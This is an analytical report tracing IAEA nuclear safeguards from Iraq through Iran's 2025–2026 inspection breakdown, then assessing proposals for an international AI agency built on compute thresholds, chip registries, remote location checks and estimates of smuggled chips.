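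### Correct and complete declarations

Iraq's declaration was correct about the fuel at Tuwaitha but omitted an entire weapons programme. Accountancy gives inspectors only an indirect check on whether a declaration is complete, for example when a reactor's operating history implies more plutonium than its owner has declared.

The NPT arguably required the agency to check that declarations were complete from the start, because it calls for safeguards on "all" material in peaceful use, but the agency lacked the means to do so. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could look for undeclared material. It also moved the deadline for reporting a new plant to when a government decides to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1.

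In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, which had two years to produce proposals. Existing agreements already allowed some of the proposed measures, and the IAEA could start using these in 1995. The others needed new legal powers and went into the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

| | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that use it | Also mines, research on the fuel cycle, every building on a nuclear site, factories for centrifuge parts, and exports of listed equipment |
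| Where inspectors can go | Strategic points on routine visits | Also any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations |
| Usual notice | A week, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site |
| What the IAEA can conclude | Declared material is still in peaceful use | All nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, if a wider evaluation finds no sign of undeclared work |

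Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector at Tuwaitha could have asked, with two hours' notice, to see the laboratory next to the reactor. Tarmiya would have been harder, because it was not on a declared nuclear site. At such a location, the protocol lets the IAEA ask to take environmental samples, but a state that cannot provide access may offer access to a nearby location or another way to answer the agency's question. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, and the NPT does not oblige the others to do so.

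Environmental sampling was the main technical advance. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles too small to see. Enrichment plants leak a little, so a particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes reactor fuel needs an explanation. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult. A particle shows that the material was present, but not how much there was or how it got there.

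The agency also began to use commercial satellite images and to accept intelligence from governments, as it had over North Korea. Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to look, but governments have their own aims and can be wrong. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the director general, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and their own searches later found no such programme either.

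### Iran's undeclared work

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors first saw Natanz in February 2003. Iran was arguably not late in declaring the plant, because no uranium had reached it and Iran had not yet accepted the new deadline.

But Iran had broken its agreement in other places. It had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and had used some to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. At a laboratory there, it had also run plutonium separation experiments, which the IAEA dates to the 1990s. Iran renovated the workshop before it let inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA later concluded that much of the contamination had come from Pakistan.

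Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 until February 2006, when the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran resumed applying the protocol, limited its enrichment and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuges. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 percent two months later.

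In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had consequently lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that seals, cameras and repeated visits provide between measurements. Inspectors who return can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they cannot reliably determine how many it made without monitoring.

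### The missing 440.9 kilograms

Inspectors could check Iran's enriched uranium until June 2025. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of it, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8.

Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Enrichment to this level has already removed more than 99 percent of the uranium-238 found in natural uranium, leaving two atoms of it for every three of uranium-235. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, has warned that the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has one (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, Associated Press,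 2026).

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

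Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). The Board then passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power station in June.

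Bushehr was still the only place open to inspectors in late 2026. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026), they returned on 12–15 September, and the reactor operating there uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. For the rest of Iran's declared programme, the IAEA could not verify how much enriched uranium there was, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. It did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November it had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

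In February 2026 ThePrint reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was still intact, and diplomats said much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from that month showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Knowledge of the uranium stock may be easier to restore than knowledge of the centrifuges, because a stock of uranium does not grow on its own. If Iran presented containers holding about 440 kilograms, inspectors could weigh and sample them and start the record again. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret. A missing 50 kilograms could be under rubble, lost as gas when a bomb broke a container, or in a hidden plant, and the accounts would look the same in each case.

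### Iran's reasons

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss renewed monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that what inspectors learned had to stay confidential.

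A government at war has good reason to worry that an inspector's notes could help an enemy choose targets. This is a more serious version of the West German and Japanese fears about trade secrets. But that danger explains only part of Iran's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Iran let them into Bushehr even after reporting several attacks there, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Yet it kept them out of research reactors that the June 2025 attacks had not affected. It also withheld written reports on its uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant in an office in Tehran, and Iran did not accept. The United States, Britain, France and Germany maintained that no technical obstacle prevented access to the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear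 sites*.

### Detection without enforcement

Before 1991, governments could not respond to Iraq's violation because inspectors had not found it. The IAEA had reported its concerns about Iran for years. The agency's Statute requires its Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board put this off at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the delay was meant to give Iran time to cooperate, and concedes that it did not work.

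The Board finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the resolution's supporters of bombing facilities under safeguards and then using the disruption as a pretext. His complaint is fair about the lost inspections, but the non-compliance finding came the day before the first attack and concerned older matters.

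Earlier reporting might not have changed much. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. The 2015 agreement suspended those sanctions, which came back into force in 2025. In 2026 new action was unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and could veto any measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Later in September the two countries vetoed even a one-year extension for the UN experts monitoring the existing sanctions, as Euronews reported in *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). On 27 October Grossi urged Iran at a Council meeting to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but three weeks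 later the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors.

Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which probably made it much harder for Iran to enrich its stock further. The strikes also interrupted the inspections that had kept track of that stock. Nobody outside Iran can confirm whether the setback to enrichment outweighed the loss of inspections, partly because nobody has inspected the plant at Isfahan.

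Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and that countries went to war anyway. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, favours a similar agency for AI but concludes that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises. He also notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Such a decision, unlike the amount of uranium a country has enriched, may leave inspectors nothing to measure.

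## Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body for advanced AI modelled on the IAEA. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Pope Francis backed similar ideas that year. The proposals contained little detail, and critics soon attacked the comparison. Brundage, who likes the idea, thinks such an agency needs access to the largest data centres and staff whom every side trusts to stick to the facts. The more detailed plans differ most on what the agency should look for.

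### Training runs, chips and thresholds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest plan. Companies planning a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP would notify their government, and might later have to pass a risk assessment before starting. An International AI Agency would align national rules, check that countries followed them, and help share the benefits of AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and would have fallen under the threshold. Belfield expected training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's to be possible by 2030, so he wants the threshold to rise over time and cover only the few largest runs.

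*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent the largest training runs. It mentions two possible triggers: 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster of connected chips. A cluster running at the second threshold would reach the first in about 28 hours. A cluster a tenth as fast would fall below the cluster threshold but could complete the same run in about 12 days. Inspectors can estimate a cluster's speed by counting its chips, but to estimate the size of a run they also need to know how long the chips worked on it.

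Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, so their threshold would have to fall. An agency would face a choice that the IAEA has never faced with plutonium. Raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs, as Belfield suggests, would exempt increasingly capable models, while lowering it as algorithms improve would require the agency to watch a growing number of companies.

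Both plans use compute as a proxy for danger. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2025) instead proposed a binding treaty on the conditions in which companies develop the most advanced models, especially artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. They cite calls to do such research in laboratories cut off from the internet, similar to the isolated laboratories that handle the deadliest germs. The treaty would require reporting and verification but would not regulate the rest of the AI industry.

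*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Auditing a company's process is closer to the real concern than counting its chips. But it gives inspectors no stock to measure, so they would depend heavily on what the company records and lets them see.

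### Borrowing the IAEA's tools one at a time

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and looks for an AI equivalent of each. It then considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. The paper takes no side on whether AI needs an agency.

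The most feasible of her three worked examples is a database of public information. The IAEA has software that searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work. It adds new items twice a day, and analysts check them and correct the labels. A research group could build something similar for AI without permission from any government or company, and could include patents and shipping records for chips. Such a database would miss a well-kept secret, but public information can be very important, as when an opposition group's announcement revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz to the world.

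Krawec gives voluntary reporting a middling rating. Some countries send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, or report more often. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add summaries of the compute they used or the results of outside audits. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so. Because the reporting would be voluntary, a company with something to hide would presumably report less.

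Krawec's third example is the closest to material accountancy. Nuclear plants must give inspectors an itemised list of their material, which feeds into the material balance. A data centre could likewise send an agency a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates this the least feasible of the three because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. The other two, which AI governance could adopt sooner, are tools that the IAEA uses to supplement its measurements.

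### Powers and incentives

| Proposal | What it would check | Threshold | Powers | Reason to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Large training runs, data centres and advanced chips | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Remote monitoring, later inspections | Access to advanced chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips, their buyers and large clusters | 10^25 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second, as examples | Audits, seizures, fines and limits built into chips | Legal access to chips |
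| Krawec's hardware inventory | All equipment in a data centre | None | Compulsory, confidential reports | A legal duty, made easier by secrecy |
| Martin and Kelly's 2025 treaty | Conditions of frontier AI development | None in FLOP | Reporting and verification | Lower risk of a shared catastrophe |

Belfield would give inspectors their powers in stages. At first the agency would only check whether companies had published what they promised. Next it would monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what the chips are calculating. Last, inspectors would visit data centres to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring, and they might check only randomly chosen chips or racks. Like the strategic points in INFCIRC/153, this limit is meant to protect trade secrets.

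Belfield compares his proposed agency with one that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. His would monitor particular companies and data centres, while theirs would certify whole countries. The IAEA's members had a similar argument in 1970, when Japan tried and failed to limit the agency to checking national controls.

Under other plans, governments would give oversight bodies more power than they have ever given the IAEA, whose inspectors can only report what they find. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of government safety institutes that could halt development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Under the Pause Button plan, the hardware could block a forbidden run.

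To persuade countries to join, Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant, much as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Canada had no such leverage over India by 1974, but Belfield argues that chip sellers would keep theirs because chips go out of date quickly and buyers keep needing new ones.

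But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. China's relations with the United States are poor, it resents the existing export controls, and Western governments fear espionage. Such an agency could still set common standards, but it would mostly inspect the countries that the United States is least worried about. Belfield points out that his plan would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. He concedes that the plan could seem to divide countries, as the NPT does, into those allowed to have a technology and those forbidden to, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

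### Disagreement, delay and enforcement

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many mention the IAEA as a model, but most of those that analyse the idea also stress its limits. For instance, private companies lead AI development, and software is harder to track than uranium. Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that it supplies useful concepts, highlights past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an AI agency would work.

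Several of the works Hatz reviewed object that governments do not agree on the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima united them about the danger of nuclear weapons. But the first UN talks on controlling nuclear weapons failed, and most countries later joined the IAEA to get nuclear technology. Some countries might likewise join an AI agency more to get chips than to prevent a catastrophe.

The leading powers are a harder case, because they do not need an agency to get the technology. Belfield found a "remarkable degree of agreement" among important governments in 2024 that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he hoped that testing models would resolve more of the disagreement. President Donald Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" in September 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

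Time is another difficulty. The IAEA took more than a decade to reach its model agreement for comprehensive safeguards. Belfield uses this history to argue for patience, and accepts that building the institutions he proposes may take decades. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is roughly right, Belfield's gradual approach would be far too slow. But the IAEA started slowly largely for political reasons, and its inspections spread quickly once the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1963. A new agency might not need a decade if the United States and China wanted it.

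Brundage uses the war over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that even a fast and competent agency could fail to prevent a crisis. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it changed course. He adds that some dangerous changes in AI might take hours or minutes. He thinks inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would struggle to track the top hundred or to detect that a company had quietly switched off a safety feature because it slowed research. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help.

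He argues that the idea is still worth pursuing because governments have many interests in common. Hardly anyone wants AI systems to escape control or to help terrorists make biological weapons. If inspectors could confirm that every large developer met some minimum standard, competitors would have less reason to cut corners. As with IAEA safeguards, this reassurance would work best for governments that already intend to comply.

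*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft treaty that would ban the development of AI that far surpasses human beings. To enforce the ban, countries could impose sanctions on a state that was developing such a system and, if other methods failed, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities, according to a *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. In Iran, attacks of this kind interrupted inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

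### What governments and companies asked for in 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings. The list did not include inspectors, although he had helped to propose a body like the IAEA three years earlier.

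Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a shared definition of AI incidents, a common way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to asking for an inspectorate. He wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let governments assess frontier models, and narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Verification could lead to an international inspectorate, but governments could also verify models through their own testing institutes.

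Altman and Amodei both told the Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since the two men first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Companies can sincerely want common rules and still be reluctant to slow down alone, which is a reason to have outside checks.

The day before the meeting, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He said the country was well ahead of China and would stay there. Earlier American policy had suggested a less firm position. In 2024 the United States had agreed with Britain, eight other countries and the European Union to form a network of government institutes that test AI models. The same year, France's national AI commission recommended going further and creating a world organisation to set binding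 standards for AI systems and their auditing.

China has sounded more willing. When Trump published a plan for American dominance in AI in July 2025, China responded by calling for more international cooperation. Martin and Kelly describe this as a reversal of the two countries' usual roles. But a general call for cooperation is much easier to make than an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

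In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. However, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study from Oxford, found no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The NPT let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons, so it is not a counterexample.

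## AI chips as the stock to be counted

Most plans for an AI agency begin with chips. Chips are physical objects that are hard to make, can carry serial numbers, and cannot be copied or emailed. The main difficulty is deciding how many chips count as a dangerous amount, because the number needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

### Who makes the chips

An advanced AI chip starts on a silicon wafer, on which a lithography machine prints circuits using ultraviolet light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make most of the world's leading chips to other companies' designs, above all Nvidia's. Even AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which opposes an IAEA for AI, describes this supply chain as highly concentrated.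 Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough, and three companies make most of that memory.

Nvidia and its main rivals in chip design (Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the American research group Epoch AI. An agency could therefore begin its accounts at a small number of factories.

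China is building its own AI chip supply chain. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips, mostly weakened versions, reached China legally, according to Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. But a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has limited how many finished chips China can assemble. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

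### Registering, locating and sampling

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide registry that would track each chip from the factory to the data centre. Sellers would check their buyers' identities, every resale would add to a chain of custody, and the chip's location would be verified after the sale.

A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip installed in Malaysia had not been moved to Beijing, but it could not identify the building. A slow reply would not prove that the chip had moved, because networks also cause delays.

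Inspectors could then visit a random sample of chips. Counting chips is much easier than measuring plutonium in a tank, because chips are separate items. If a data centre declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 were gone, inspectors who looked for 230 chosen at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing, by the IAEA's sampling formula. They would also need proof when an operator scrapped a broken chip. Otherwise a government could hide a diversion by overstating its scrap, much as a reprocessing plant could overstate the plutonium in its waste.

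*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips instead of data centres. It puts the number of data centres above 5 megawatts in the hundreds or thousands, and some of these run classified government networks. More than 80 percent of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so most inspections would be at sites with no AI chips.

### The world stock

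Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, the total sold would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

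Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the compute in operation. Of the compute added since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Much of the stock is in very large data centres. Two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic had an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those in use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. One of them, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 4 percent of the AI computing capacity running worldwide at the end of 2025. Inspectors could see a large share of the world's AI chips by visiting the data centres of a few owners.

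These estimates are rough. In most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed around a million H100-equivalents, 5 percent of the total, from its ownership figures because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. But Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, so an agency with the manufacturers' sales records should be able to make much more accurate estimates.

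### How many chips a training run takes

Suppose a company wants to do a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's plan, in 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves at a precision common in training, and the company gets 40 percent of that in practice. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so:

chips = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

Newer chips reduce the number needed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 14,000 of them could do the same run. Leading companies also do much larger training runs. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used in leading runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

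| Training run, over 90 days | H100s | TPUv7s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 161,000 | 70,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP (one more year of growth) | 804,000 | 349,000 |

The company could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would take about 290 days. Nuclear material has no such trade-off, since keeping 2 kilograms of plutonium for longer does not make it enough for a bomb. Chips can also be reused after the run, like the centrifuges in Sastry and colleagues' comparison, so a threshold for chips would have to specify both a number of chips and a length of time.

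### Chips that nobody can trace

The United States first restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and sales to Huawei. In October 2022 it imposed controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and it tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the controls, but it lifted that restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the H20.

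Tighter controls made smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world stock and a third of China's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it took the reported diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that journalists and officials had discovered a quarter of the total. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second gave 700,000. The American think tank CNAS (2025), whose method Epoch AI partly borrowed, had estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

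At 32,000 H100s per run, there are enough smuggled chips for 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP by the central estimate, and nine by the low one. But the chips are spread out, and one dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes closest to a material balance. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips is roughly equivalent to material unaccounted for (MUF), and would be more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The difference does not prove diversion, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the chips reached China.

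Trade statistics contain something like a shipper/receiver difference. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could customs offices classifying goods differently.

All this happened without a registry or international inspectors, so it is poor evidence that counting would fail. In the largest alleged scheme, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Prosecutors also say the company had nowhere to store or use so many machines, which an inspector might have noticed on a single visit.

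An agency that started now would still inherit a large stock of chips without records. The same problem had made it too late by 1953 to count American and Soviet bombs. Growth in chip sales would reduce the unrecorded share. If the total stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, an agency that registered only new chips would cover 60 percent of it after one year and 84 percent after two. But the old chips would keep working for several years, and 50 million H100-equivalents are enough for more than 1,500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

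### A threshold that keeps falling

Unlike the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, a chip threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 10,700 after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three.

Tripling each year is close to several published estimates, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that the factor was about four. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated three, but based this on the prices of running models, which are only indirect evidence about training.

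Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by experiment. They took a published model design and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data had reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, they had reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to 9,100 after two years, compared with 2,000 at Amodei's rate.

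Their models used at most a ten-millionth of the compute in the 10^26 example, and results from models that small may not carry over to larger ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. This helps inspectors somewhat, because a technique that triples the efficiency of a run on 32,000 chips may do less for a cheat with 3,600, so the threshold might fall more slowly than the headline rate implies.

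The newest evidence points the other way but is hard to interpret. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

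A company can lower loss by using more chips or by using them better, but only better use lowers the threshold. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and much larger runs almost at once. On this reading, the steep curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up and will not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data were limited.

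Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, which would track a model's ability more closely than the number of chips does. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The omission is large, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's chart despite almost three years of progress between them. To measure loss, inspectors would also need access to the models and could not just count chips.

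Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest keeping a FLOP threshold and letting an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its FLOP thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. A treaty could do the same if governments agreed in advance to the wider inspections that lower thresholds would bring.

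### Hidden, scattered and rented chips

A falling threshold also makes secret data centres harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, so 32,000 would need about 32 megawatts. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Analysts could examine a list that long one site at a time. But if the threshold fell to a third of its level each year, after two years it would be about 3,600 chips, which would draw less than 4 megawatts. As many as 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and so do large hospitals, hotels and cold stores.

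Satellites can photograph a data centre's construction and cooling equipment, and electricity records can reveal a building that uses too much power for its stated purpose. Seismic sensors can pick up activity underground. Each method has limits. Electricity records, for example, require the power company's help, which a cheating government would presumably not allow. The particles that an enrichment plant sheds identify what it does, but the heat from a data centre does not, because many other buildings also release heat.

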